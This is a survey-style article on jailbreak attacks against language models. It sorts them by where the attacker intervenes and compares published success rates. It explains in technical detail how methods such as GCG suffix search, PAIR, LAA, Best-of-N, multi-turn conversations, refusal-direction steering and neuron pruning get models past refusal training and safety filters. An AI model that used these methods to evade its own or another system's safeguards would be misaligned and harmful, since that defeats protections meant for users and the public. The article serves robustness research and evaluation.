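# Attack surfaces for jailbreaking language models: prompts, embeddings and internal components

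## How a model processes a request and where an attack can enter

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it and repeats. Companies that turn these models into assistants also train them to decline some requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an intervention that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

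Most people know jailbreaks as prompts. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recalls the early example of "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a role that users asked ChatGPT to play in its first months. But attackers can change more than the prompt. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others publish the weights of some of their models, which are the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine, pause the computation partway through, overwrite a number and let it continue. The attack level is the point at which the attacker changes the computation, which can be the text, the input embeddings, the hidden states, single components inside the layers, or the weights.

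### From the request to the answer

When a user types *How do I boil an egg?* into a chat window, the chat software places the question in a longer text and passes that to the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of region in this text: a system prompt, where the developer sets out how the model should behave; the user's messages; and the answers the model has produced so far. Special markers separate the regions. Users can write anything in their own region, and they carry out a text-level attack when what they write there gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They can do this with a cover story, a translation into a rare language, or a string of apparent nonsense at the end of the request.

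A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, short strings from a fixed list. The egg question becomes about seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. An attacker who uses an algorithm to choose tokens one by one is still working at the text level, because the model receives the result as text.

Next, the model replaces each token with a vector, called an input embedding. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) write the model as $\widetilde{\mathcal M}(\mathcal E(\mathcal T(x)))$, where $\mathcal T$ turns the text $x$ into tokens, $\mathcal E$ replaces each token with its vector in $\mathbb R^d$, and $\widetilde{\mathcal M}$ is the rest of the model (the tilde indicates that the output is partly random). In Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model used in many jailbreak papers, $d$ is 4,096, so seven tokens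 become a grid of 4,096 by 7 numbers. An embedding-level attack adds a matrix $Z$ directly to this grid, producing $\widetilde{\mathcal M}(\mathcal E(\mathcal T(x)) + Z)$. The model has about 128,000 tokens, so only that many points in the 4,096-dimensional space correspond to anything a user could type, but $Z$ can move each vector to any other point.

The grid now passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer takes one vector per token position and returns one vector per position. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the input embedding. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer performs two additions:

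$$u_i = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{r} a_{i,r}, \qquad h_i^{(\ell)} = u_i + F(u_i).$$

The terms $a_{i,r}$ come from the layer's attention heads, and $F$ is its feed-forward network. The heads and the network only add to the running total, which researchers often call the residual stream.

An attention head moves information between positions. For position $i$ it computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It then takes a weighted average of the values,

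$$\sum_{j\le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{m})},$$

where $m$ is the length of the keys, and a final matrix maps the average back to $d$ numbers. At the position of *egg*, some head may put most of its weight on *boil*, and the vector for *egg* then carries the information that someone wants to boil it. The feed-forward network, by contrast, works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 14,336 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Each computes a single number from $u_i$ and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by that number. Some models keep several such networks, called experts, in a layer and route each token through only a few of them.

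Inside the layers, a hidden-state attack overwrites or shifts the whole vector $h$, most often by steering, which replaces $h$ with $h + cv$ for a chosen vector $v$ and strength $c$. A natural choice for $v$ is a refusal direction, which makes the model refuse more when added and less when removed. A component-level attack targets something smaller, such as a neuron, an expert, or a single head whose output the attacker sets to zero.

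After the last layer only the hidden state $h$ at the final position matters for the next token. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, give the standard formula,

$$p_\theta(x_s \mid x_{1:s-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_{x_s},$$

in which $W$ and $b$ turn the hidden state into one score per token and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the egg question, *Place* or *Bring* might get a large share. The software draws a token, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws the marker that ends the answer.

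The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights: the embedding table, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the neurons' vectors, $W$ and $b$. A weight-level attack changes these weights, for example by further training. The change stays in the model file, whereas a steering vector has no effect once the attacker stops adding it.

Some attacks do not fit neatly into one level. NeuroStrike prunes neurons involved in refusal, which means setting some weights to zero. Dubey and colleagues call it "activation-level" but note in the same sentence that it overwrites weights. It fits best at the component level because it targets single neurons. Chu and colleagues also count as a jailbreak a method that changes only the sampling settings, such as how randomly the next token is chosen. This method acts at the end of the pipeline and belongs to none of the five levels. A change at any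 level also affects everything after it, so a successful role-play prompt works by producing different hidden states. An attack's level therefore tells us where the attacker makes the change, but not where in the model the refusal fails.

### Refusal training and the attack success rate

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. At that stage, the model will continue a harmful request about as readily as a request for an egg recipe. Developers then train it further, first on example conversations and then on people's preferences between answers, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. This training shifts next-token probabilities so that the opening words of a refusal become likely after a harmful request. The same weights produce both the refusal and the egg recipe. A company may put separate filters around the model, but the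 refusal itself is learned behaviour, and Peláez-González and colleagues point out that the preference data can never cover all the kinds of text that pre-training covered.

Researchers measure jailbreaks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge rules that the attack worked. With $N$ requests, $y_i$ the answer to the $i$-th, and $J(y_i)=1$ when the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise,

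$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(y_i).$$

The judge is usually another language model. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 label each answer yes or no on three criteria: whether it adds anything to the question, whether it gives what the attacker wanted, and whether it contains any of the requested content. They counted an attack as successful only when all three labels were yes. On 640 answers that people also labelled, GPT-4's judgments matched theirs 94.84% of the time.

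The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many tries each question gets and how often the model gives harmful answers without an attack. For most methods, Chu and colleagues generated one answer per jailbreak prompt, but for the method that varies sampling settings they generated 50 and counted a success if any one of them worked. If each try had an independent 10% chance, 20 tries would give at least one success 88% of the time, and 50 tries 99.5% of the time. Dubey and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to six open-weight models with no attack, 20 tries each. Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer to 8% of the requests and Mistral-7B to 99%. A high ASR on Mistral-7B is therefore almost no evidence that an attack works, because the model answered nearly all the requests without one.

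Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 studies of prompt security in *SoK*. They treat attack success rate (ASR) as a property of the combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, rather than of the attack alone. When they judged identical outputs again, the ASR changed with the description of the harmful behaviour given to the judge. They also found that ASR can be low because the model lacks ability. A model that cannot decode a ciphered request gives no harmful answer, so it is counted as safe.

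### Finding an attack and delivering it

An attacker needs two kinds of access to a model. Search access is what he must be able to see to find an attack, and delivery access is what he must be able to change to carry it out. The difference is clearest with the adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an algorithm such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) selects using gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the model's output. Computing gradients requires the weights of some model, but the attacker can deliver the finished suffix through a text box, which may belong to a different model whose weights are private.

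The usual labels for attacks describe what the attacker can see, not the level at which the attack enters the model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, while a white-box attacker sees everything, including weights and gradients. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) defines a grey-box attacker as one who gets partial signals, such as token probabilities. Tan and colleagues classify both GCG and SCAV as white-box, although GCG produces text and SCAV is best known for adding a steering vector to hidden states. They also list GCG's algorithm a second time, in a version that finds suffixes on open models and sends them to a target without querying it during the search. To accommodate this version, their table has separate columns for access to the target and access to a source model.

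Because access is defined so loosely, authors also classify the same method differently. Chu and colleagues classify LAA, a random search over suffixes, as black-box, but *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* classifies it as grey-box because the search relies on token probabilities. Chu and colleagues treat changing the sampling settings as white-box. Hong and colleagues put it in the black-box branch of their scheme, with a note that it is really grey-box.

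An attacker can use a public model to search for attacks on private products built on it. Tan and colleagues optimised suffixes on openly released models and tried them on versions that had since been trained further for particular tasks. Suffixes optimised on a model's own ancestor transferred much better than those from unrelated models.

Dubey and colleagues' attack adds random noise to the input embeddings and tries again until a harmful answer appears. The attacker needs no gradients, weights or knowledge of the embedding table, but must be able to change the model's input vectors, which ordinary chat interfaces don't allow. The attack therefore requires little knowledge of the model but much more control over it than any prompt attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue more generally, in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, that the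 attack surface should be separated from the attacker's capability.

| Who | What he can write | Levels he can reach | What he can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted chat | His own messages | Text | Answers |
| API user with token probabilities | Messages, usually also the system prompt | Text | Answers and the probabilities of some tokens |
| API user with answer prefilling | The same, plus the first words of the answer | Text | Answers |
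| API user with fine-tuning | Training examples, within the provider's rules | Text, and weights through the provider's training job | Answers of the retrained model |
| Holder of open weights | Everything | All five | Everything, including gradients |

Some leading services have been removing extra features from their APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a hosted model. One such feature is answer prefilling, which lets a developer write the opening of a reply for the model to continue. Developers could do this with earlier Claude models by following Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, so Peláez-González and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote in 2025 that vendors make prefilling impossible. Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept prefilled answers through any cloud provider, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably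 across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents. Prefilling has remained available elsewhere. LiteLLM's documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, for example, demonstrates it with a hosted DeepSeek model.

Access to token probabilities has also become less consistent. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message from OpenAI's GPT-5 series that reasoning models do not support them. Another developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that he does receive the probabilities when he turns reasoning off. OpenAI has also restricted fine-tuning. It closed self-serve training on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and on July 2 to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. Remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.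 The software company Tessl noted after the announcement that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude still offered managed fine-tuning to business customers through cloud platforms.

Only the last row of the table includes embeddings, hidden states and components. Besides people who hold the weights, an insider at the company or someone who tampers with the model files before release could access them, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include both among their attackers. Fine-tuning customers can change the weights, which many authors regard as the deepest level, but they have no access to the hidden states.

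### What "deep" means

The depth claim is that jailbreaks succeed more often the deeper in the model they act. Whether this is true depends on what "deeper" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three senses.

One is the attacker's access to the model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, sort white-box attacks by how far the attacker intervenes in the model's decision process, placing gradient-based attacks first, then attacks that use the model's output scores, then fine-tuning. They write that increasing access enables "progressively stronger and more persistent alignment degradation". This ordering does not quite fit their own observation that attacks on output scores need less access than gradient attacks and remain highly competitive. Hong and colleagues make the milder claim that access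 to internals makes fundamentally stronger strategies possible. This claim concerns what an attacker could try and does not by itself predict a higher attack success rate (ASR).

"Deep" can also refer to position in the stack of layers, so that layer 30 is deeper than layer 3, or to how fine-grained the target is, so that a single attention head is deeper than the whole hidden state it contributes to. *Depth Charge* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which states the depth claim with the least qualification, uses the word in all three ways.

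The access an attack requires, the layer where it acts and how fine-grained its target is can vary separately. Steering at layer 3 requires more access than any prompt, yet it acts early in the model and on a coarse target. Silencing one head in layer 2 is as fine-grained as attacking a head in layer 30, but it acts much earlier. Further training changes every layer, so it has no single position. To test the claim about access, one would compare prompts with, say, steering on the same models and requests. To test the claim about layers, one would apply the same intervention at different layers, and for grain, one would compare heads or neurons with whole hidden states in the same layer. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the other two.

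The names of the levels are not settled either. *Depth Charge* uses "embedding-level" for a category that includes steering of hidden states. Dubey and colleagues put suffixes made of optimised embedding vectors under "prompt-level", along with suffixes made of ordinary tokens. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts "token-level" with "prompt-level" attacks, and both kinds consist of text. Two papers on "embedding attacks" may therefore have tested different things, so readers have to check what the attacker overwrote.

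### Other ways of sorting jailbreaks

Most surveys do not sort attacks by level, and they place the gradient-found suffix, a text-level attack, in different categories. Hong and colleagues, who sort largely by mechanism, put it under white-box optimisation. Chu and colleagues sort by how the jailbreak prompt is produced and call it feedback-based, along with PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt according to the prompt's scores. Peláez-González and colleagues sort by the training weakness an attack exploits, so the suffix would count as a failure of robustness in their scheme. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort by the stages of a system's life cycle and place it in the prompting and inference stage.

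Sorting by mechanism suits people who have to choose a defence. Chu and colleagues found that methods which mutate known jailbreak prompts work well against undefended models and transfer well between them, but that even lightweight defence models stop them completely, because the mutated prompts still resemble one another. Real attacks mix mechanisms, which makes them hard to sort. Hong and colleagues give each method every label that applies, whereas the Security Cube benchmark gives it only the dominant one. Comparisons between whole categories are fragile either way. Hong and colleagues saw one category's apparent advantage reverse when they left out a single method.

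Classifying attacks by the training weakness they exploit is more useful to people who train models. Peláez-González and colleagues describe one weakness as competing objectives, where a request pits helpfulness against harmlessness, for example by posing a harmful question as an educational one. Another is mismatched generalisation, where pre-training covered a kind of text that refusal training missed. Translation into Zulu, one of the attacks in Chu and colleagues' set, is a good example of this mismatch. A third is lack of robustness, where refusal training did cover the area, but so thinly that small perturbations get through. Each weakness suggests a different fix to the training data. However, the scheme describes regions of language, and a steering vector does not change the text, so it is hard to say which region the vector exploits.

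Classifying attacks by lifecycle stage gives a wider view. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) splits the work on data alone into six. This helps an organisation decide who should guard what, since "poisoning" can mean tampering with pre-training data, a document store or an agent's memory, and different teams look after each. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly sort attacks on AI agents, which plan, use tools and keep memories, by the component the attack goes through. In their experiments, a filter could clean up the final answer while planning, memory or tool use remained unsafe, which an ASR computed on final answers would miss. Lifecycle stages do little to distinguish attacks inside the model, however, because adding noise to embeddings, applying a steering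 vector and silencing an attention head all happen at inference.

Sorting attacks by level shows which part of the system an attacker must be able to change, and therefore who can carry out the attack. Apart from fine-tuning services, the levels below the text are open mainly to people who run the model themselves, and they also decide whether any filter runs with it. Sorting by level is less useful for telling prompts apart. It puts a role-play story in the same class as a suffix of gibberish, although a filter that looks for improbable text would catch only the gibberish.

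## Attacks through the text of the prompt

Anyone who can type to a model can try a text-level attack, and most published jailbreaks work this way. Attackers find the text they send in very different ways. Some write it in a few minutes, some have a second model write it, and some run hundreds of thousands of computations on the target model's weights. Because delivery access stays the same while search access varies, text-level attacks are a good test of one part of the depth claim. If seeing more of the model helps an attacker, the benefit should show up here.

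### Prompts written by people and by other models

The oldest attacks are human-written framings. The attacker puts the request inside a story, an appeal to some legitimate purpose, a cipher or a programming exercise, so that the model treats it as a more ordinary task. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call many of these attacks "strategy-based" in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, which introduced the Security Cube benchmark. They think the best framings carry over between models because different models have gaps in their refusal training in the same places. Inventing a framing takes ingenuity, but using it afterwards requires no search. However, a fixed wording gives developers something definite to train against.

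Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses a second language model to write the attack prompts. This attacker model proposes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model uses the answer and score to revise the prompt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) follows several revisions at once and drops the unpromising ones. AutoDAN-Turbo keeps a library of successful strategies and combines them into new prompts. All three methods require access only to the target's answers.

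The older AutoDAN works differently despite its similar name. It starts from human-written jailbreak prompts, mixes and mutates them over many generations, and keeps the versions that give a compliant opening the highest probability. Attackers normally have to run the model themselves to compute that probability for any text they choose, so most authors classify AutoDAN as white-box, although its search does not depend on gradients.

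Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation. The attacker opens with harmless questions and builds each later message on the model's answers, so that no single message looks like the full request. Xu and colleagues point out that safety training sets consist mostly of short, single exchanges and include few long conversations. In Security Cube, a multi-turn attack named ActorBreaker had an average success rate of 61% across ten models, and its lowest rate on any model was 25%.

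Best-of-N involves the least thought of all. The attacker makes random small changes to the surface of the request, such as its spelling or layout, sends the variant, and repeats until one gets through. If $p_i$ is the chance that a single variant of request $i$ succeeds, and the tries are independent, the expected success rate after $B$ tries on $n$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^B\right].$$

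Requests with a moderate $p_i$ fall early, requests with a tiny $p_i$ fall late, and requests with $p_i=0$ never fall.

### Searching for tokens with gradients

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the token search that most later ones build on. The attacker leaves the request $x$ as it is and appends a suffix $s$. He also fixes a target opening $y^\star$ of $H$ tokens, in which the model agrees and restates the request, and looks for the suffix that minimises

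$$\mathcal L(s) = -\log p_\theta(y^\star \mid x, s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, s, y^\star_{<t}).$$

Minimising this loss maximises the probability that the answer begins with $y^\star$. Zou and colleagues aim at the opening because a harmful request has many possible answers and the attacker does not need a particular one. A model that has begun to comply usually continues, since it predicts each token from the preceding ones. The target also restates the request because, if it were only a word of agreement, a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke would also lower the loss.

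An attacker can't try every suffix, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, even a ten-token suffix has about $10^{51}$ versions. GCG instead improves one suffix step by step. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate how much swapping in each token in the vocabulary at each position would lower the loss. It shortlists the most promising swaps for each position, randomly samples from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix to measure the true loss, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. To find one suffix that works on many requests or several models, the attacker minimizes the sum of their losses.

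The measuring step is necessary because the gradient is a poor guide to swaps between tokens. Suppose the current token has the embedding $e_u$ and a candidate has $e_v$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $e_u$. Then

$$\mathcal L(e_v) = \mathcal L(e_u) + g\cdot(e_v-e_u) + R,$$

where $R$ is the error of the straight-line estimate. GCG ranks candidates by the middle term and ignores $R$. For a tiny step that is fine, because $R$ shrinks faster than the step does. But no token lies a tiny step away from another, so every swap is a jump.

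Ranking moves by the gradient can put one that raises the loss ahead of one that lowers it. For example, the loss $z^2$ has slope 2 at $z=1$. For a move to $z=0.9$, the slope predicts a drop of 0.2, and the real drop is 0.19. For a move to $z=-2$, it predicts a drop of 6, but the loss rises by 3.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) describes the same fault in terms of direction. The product $g\cdot(e_v-e_u)$ grows when a candidate lies in the right direction, but also when it is merely far from the current token, so GCG can favour large, badly aligned swaps. In *Faster-GCG* (2024, since updated with 2026 models), Li, Li and colleagues measured how well the predicted ranking of shortlisted tokens matched the real one. Agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.285 when they penalised candidates far from the current token. They measured only within the shortlist, so the gradient may still help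 to separate the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary. But it is almost no help in choosing among the shortlisted tokens, and the original GCG compensates by running the model about 256,000 times per request.

Searching in continuous space and then converting the result to tokens does not avoid the difficulty of discrete search. Zou and colleagues tested two earlier methods of this kind, PEZ and GBDA. These methods jailbroke Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, on 11% and 4% of requests respectively, and Llama-2-7B-Chat on none. An attacker who can deliver an image or change the embeddings directly does not need to convert the result to tokens.

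### What token search achieved in 2023 and since

GCG, using a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, succeeded on 99% against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attacker had full access to both models, so the gap comes from differences between the models. AutoPrompt, another token search, reached 95% and 45%. Unlike GCG, it picks the position to change before evaluating candidate replacements, which is the main difference between the two methods.

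On Llama 2, a single suffix shared across requests worked more often than suffixes optimised separately for each request. Zou and colleagues optimised the shared suffix on 25 requests, and it worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Their procedure adds each request only after finding a suffix that works on the earlier ones, which may have helped.

Researchers have since changed nearly every part of GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists variants with new objectives, starting points and positions for the adversarial tokens, as well as a model trained on successful suffixes to write more of them. Li and colleagues compared several variants under equal search budgets on five small open models, the newest being Qwen3.5-4B from February 2026. They measured success as an average harmfulness score, using the best of ten suffixes, so their figure is not the percentage of requests that succeeded.

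By that measure, the original GCG still averaged 65.8%. I-GCG, a 2025 refinement, raised the result on Llama-2-7B from 58.2% to 89.6% but did worse than the original on all four newer models. Llama 2 has been a standard target since 2023, and some of the progress in this literature may apply only to that model. The strongest version of Li and colleagues' own method averaged 78.1% and reached 88.7% on Qwen3.5-4B.

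That last figure is for Qwen3.5-4B answering directly. When Li and colleagues switched on its reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before answering, their best attack fell to 37.4% and GCG fell from 77.9% to 30.5%. The attacker had access to the same weights and gradients in both conditions.

In the same experiments, loss was only loosely related to success. On Gemma-3-4B, AutoDAN and a faster variant of GCG both scored 71.8%, although AutoDAN's average loss was 5.74 and the GCG variant's was 0.66. AutoDAN's readable prompts evidently got compliant answers that did not begin with the target opening, so minimizing the loss may be a slightly different problem from getting the model to comply.

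AI agents now design token searches too. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 earlier methods and let them propose, test and revise new ones. The best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. The target is an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, so success means getting past a safety filter, not getting a harmful answer from a chat model. Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning known ideas, and agents without the library did much worse.

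### Whether more search access brings more success

Li and colleagues also ran PAIR, which uses only the model's answers, on the models they attacked with GCG. PAIR averaged 67.4% and GCG 65.8%, but the gap varied widely by model. PAIR scored 16 to 21 points higher on Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, while GCG scored 15 points higher on Llama-2-7B and 31 points higher on Qwen3.5-4B.

The two attacks differ in more than access. GCG must keep the request word for word and can add only a short string, while PAIR can rewrite the whole prompt at any length. This freedom may help PAIR as much as gradients help GCG. Li and colleagues also gave GCG an eighth of its original search budget, although on Llama-2-7B the full budget raised its score only from 58.2% to 65.5%.

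*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* compares attacks at three levels of access, using PAIR as the black-box attack, LAA as the grey-box attack and AutoDAN as the white-box attack. LAA, one of the simple adaptive attacks that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published in 2024, puts the request into a human-written template and adds a suffix, which it then changes at random. It keeps a change when the target's token probabilities show that a compliant first word has become more likely. The comparison used 50 requests that got no harmful answers without an attack, and it counted an attack as successful only when GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10.

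| Target | PAIR (answers only) | LAA (token probabilities) | AutoDAN (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 98% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% | 96% | 82% |
| Average | 10% | 69% | 35% |

Success rates do not rise consistently from left to right, as access increases, on any of the seven models. LAA beats AutoDAN on six, and the exception, Llama-2-7B, depends on how the target model chooses tokens. This experiment made the target always choose its most probable token, whereas the original LAA experiments let it sample. With sampling, LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B rises from 2% to 20%.

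The two attacks also use more similar information than their labels suggest. AutoDAN scores its candidates by the probability of a compliant opening, and LAA uses much the same score. Their results differ because they start from different templates and search differently. The comparison does give some evidence that access matters, since PAIR, which gets no probabilities, has by far the lowest average. But PAIR's results also depend on how capable its attacker model is, and this study used an old version of GPT-3.5.

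In Security Cube, Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Only LAA uses the target's probabilities; the others use only its answers. Two of those others had the highest average success rates. ReNeLLM, which has a model reword the request and then nests it inside another task, averaged 67%, and ActorBreaker averaged 61%. LAA came third with 58%.

LAA's average combines two very different sets of results. For GPT-3.5 and five open-weight models, it succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests, the best or joint best result for each model. For Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded on 0% to 5%, while ActorBreaker succeeded on 25% to 73%. Xu and colleagues attribute the newer models' resistance to better safety training. But all four are closed models, and LAA's usual signal may not have been available. The benchmark therefore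 can't show whether the attack failed for lack of information or because the models had become harder to break.

LAA also used the most tokens of any attack. On Llama-3-8B it used about 444,000 per request, compared with 74,000 for PAIR and 900 for CodeAttacker, a fixed framing that disguises the request as a coding task. LAA succeeded on 97% of requests to that model and CodeAttacker on 57.5%, so the extra information and tokens clearly helped there. Averaged over all ten models, however, CodeAttacker's success rate was only three percentage points lower than LAA's.

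### Rankings under an equal number of calls

These comparisons let each attack spend whatever its designers chose. PAIR might send a target 20 prompts where Best-of-N sends hundreds, and a success counts the same in either case. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target. With $G(x_i, y_{i,b})=1$ if the judge finds that the answer to call $b$ fulfils request $x_i$, they define

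$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le b\le B} G(x_i,y_{i,b}),$$

which is the share of requests that an attack breaks within $B$ calls.

The ranking of the attacks depends on the call budget $B$. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led Best-of-N, a random method, by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. A single coding template reached 62% with one call and stayed ahead of both PAIR and Best-of-N through the first ten. Looking only at the results for 100 calls would therefore hide TAP's advantage over Best-of-N when the attacker's account is likely to be suspended after a few tries.

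He and colleagues then averaged each attack's success rate over five models from the Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and GPT-4o families. ReNeLLM had the highest average, 98.7%, and needed about four calls per request. CodeAttack, the set of eight coding templates that includes that single template, reached 90.7%. Best-of-N reached 81.3%, followed by TAP at 70.3%, AutoDAN-Turbo at 61.7% and PAIR at 60.8%. The elaborate attacks that learn from the target's answers mostly had lower success rates than those using fixed templates or random noise.

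AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded about 90% of the time on the Llama models, but only 38.5% and 16.0% of the time on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in nearly the same words every time, which gives very little information to an attack that chooses its next strategy based on the last answer. If they are right, black-box access is less useful against some models than others. Token probabilities could still vary when the refusals are identical, so an attacker with grey-box access might have a real advantage.

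Attacks that use an attacker model make calls to that model as well as to the target. ReNeLLM makes few calls to the target because it first rewrites its prompts many times with the attacker model. He et al. found no attack of this kind that made few calls to both models at every level of success.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, so that gradient steps, attacker calls, target calls and judge calls all count toward one total. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, that is 1.6 trillion, so GCG's original 256,000 runs take about $4\times10^{17}$. A black-box search that makes 100 calls of 500 tokens each to the same model, with prompts written by an attacker model of equal size, takes about $1.6\times10^{15}$. By this rough estimate, the original GCG uses about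 250 times as much computation per request as the black-box search. Li and colleagues ran GCG with an eighth of its original computation, which is still about 30 times as much as the black-box search, and its average across their five models was no higher than PAIR's.

He and colleagues object that nobody outside the company knows how much computation a closed model uses, and that every call to a hosted model risks detection, while computation on the attacker's own machine does not. Both objections are fair, and their relevance depends on whether the attacker has open weights and cares about computation, or uses a hosted chat and cares about the number of calls.

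Even with equal budgets, success rates mean little outside their own study. On Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR scored 4% in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, 79.5% in *Fair ASR* and 85.0% in Li and colleagues' tests. These studies used different requests, judges and attacker models. Best-of-N averaged 81% in *Fair ASR* and 18% in Security Cube, which tested other models with another judge. These gaps are larger than nearly all the differences between black-box and white-box attacks, so only comparisons within a study can show how much greater access to a model helps an attacker.

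### Transfer from one model to another

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested how well suffixes transfer to models the attacker cannot see inside. They optimised the suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on closed models with 388 new requests. A single suffix worked on 47% of the requests to GPT-3.5, 29% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. At least one of several suffixes worked on 87% of the requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests without any attack.

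They suspected that the high success rates on the GPT models had to do with Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that a longer search could lower success on the closed models. Beyond a certain point, the loss on the open models kept falling, but the suffix had become too closely fitted to those models to transfer as well.

Suffixes of this kind transfer much less well to newer closed models. Li and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on Qwen3.5-4B and tested them on three models released in 2025. GCG scored 77.9% on Qwen3.5-4B itself, but its suffixes scored 16.0% on Claude Sonnet 4, 4.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.0% on GPT-5-mini. Li and colleagues' improved search added at most 5.5 points on these three models.

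Readable prompts may transfer better between models. In Security Cube, Xu and colleagues wrote attacks for four source models and tried them on three others, all open. LAA, which uses a template, had the highest average success rate on the new targets (43%), followed by persuasion prompts (36%) and ReNeLLM (32%). The benchmark also reports a transfer ratio $\gamma=\eta/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the success rate on the source and $\eta$ is the rate on the target. This ratio can be misleading, since the attack with the highest ratio, 2.62, succeeded on only 11% of requests to the new targets and did even worse on the sources. PAIR's ratio was 1.34. Xu and colleagues think that prompts developed against a well-defended model can fail there and still get past a weaker one.

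Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that suffixes transfer best from a model's own ancestor. They also measured how much success an attacker loses when the parent model is public but the fine-tuned model is private. They fine-tuned five versions of each of eight public models on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and counted a transfer only when a prompt worked on both the parent and the fine-tuned version. GCG suffixes from the parent succeeded between a third and just over half as often as GCG did with full access to the fine-tuned models. For Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.8% with full access.

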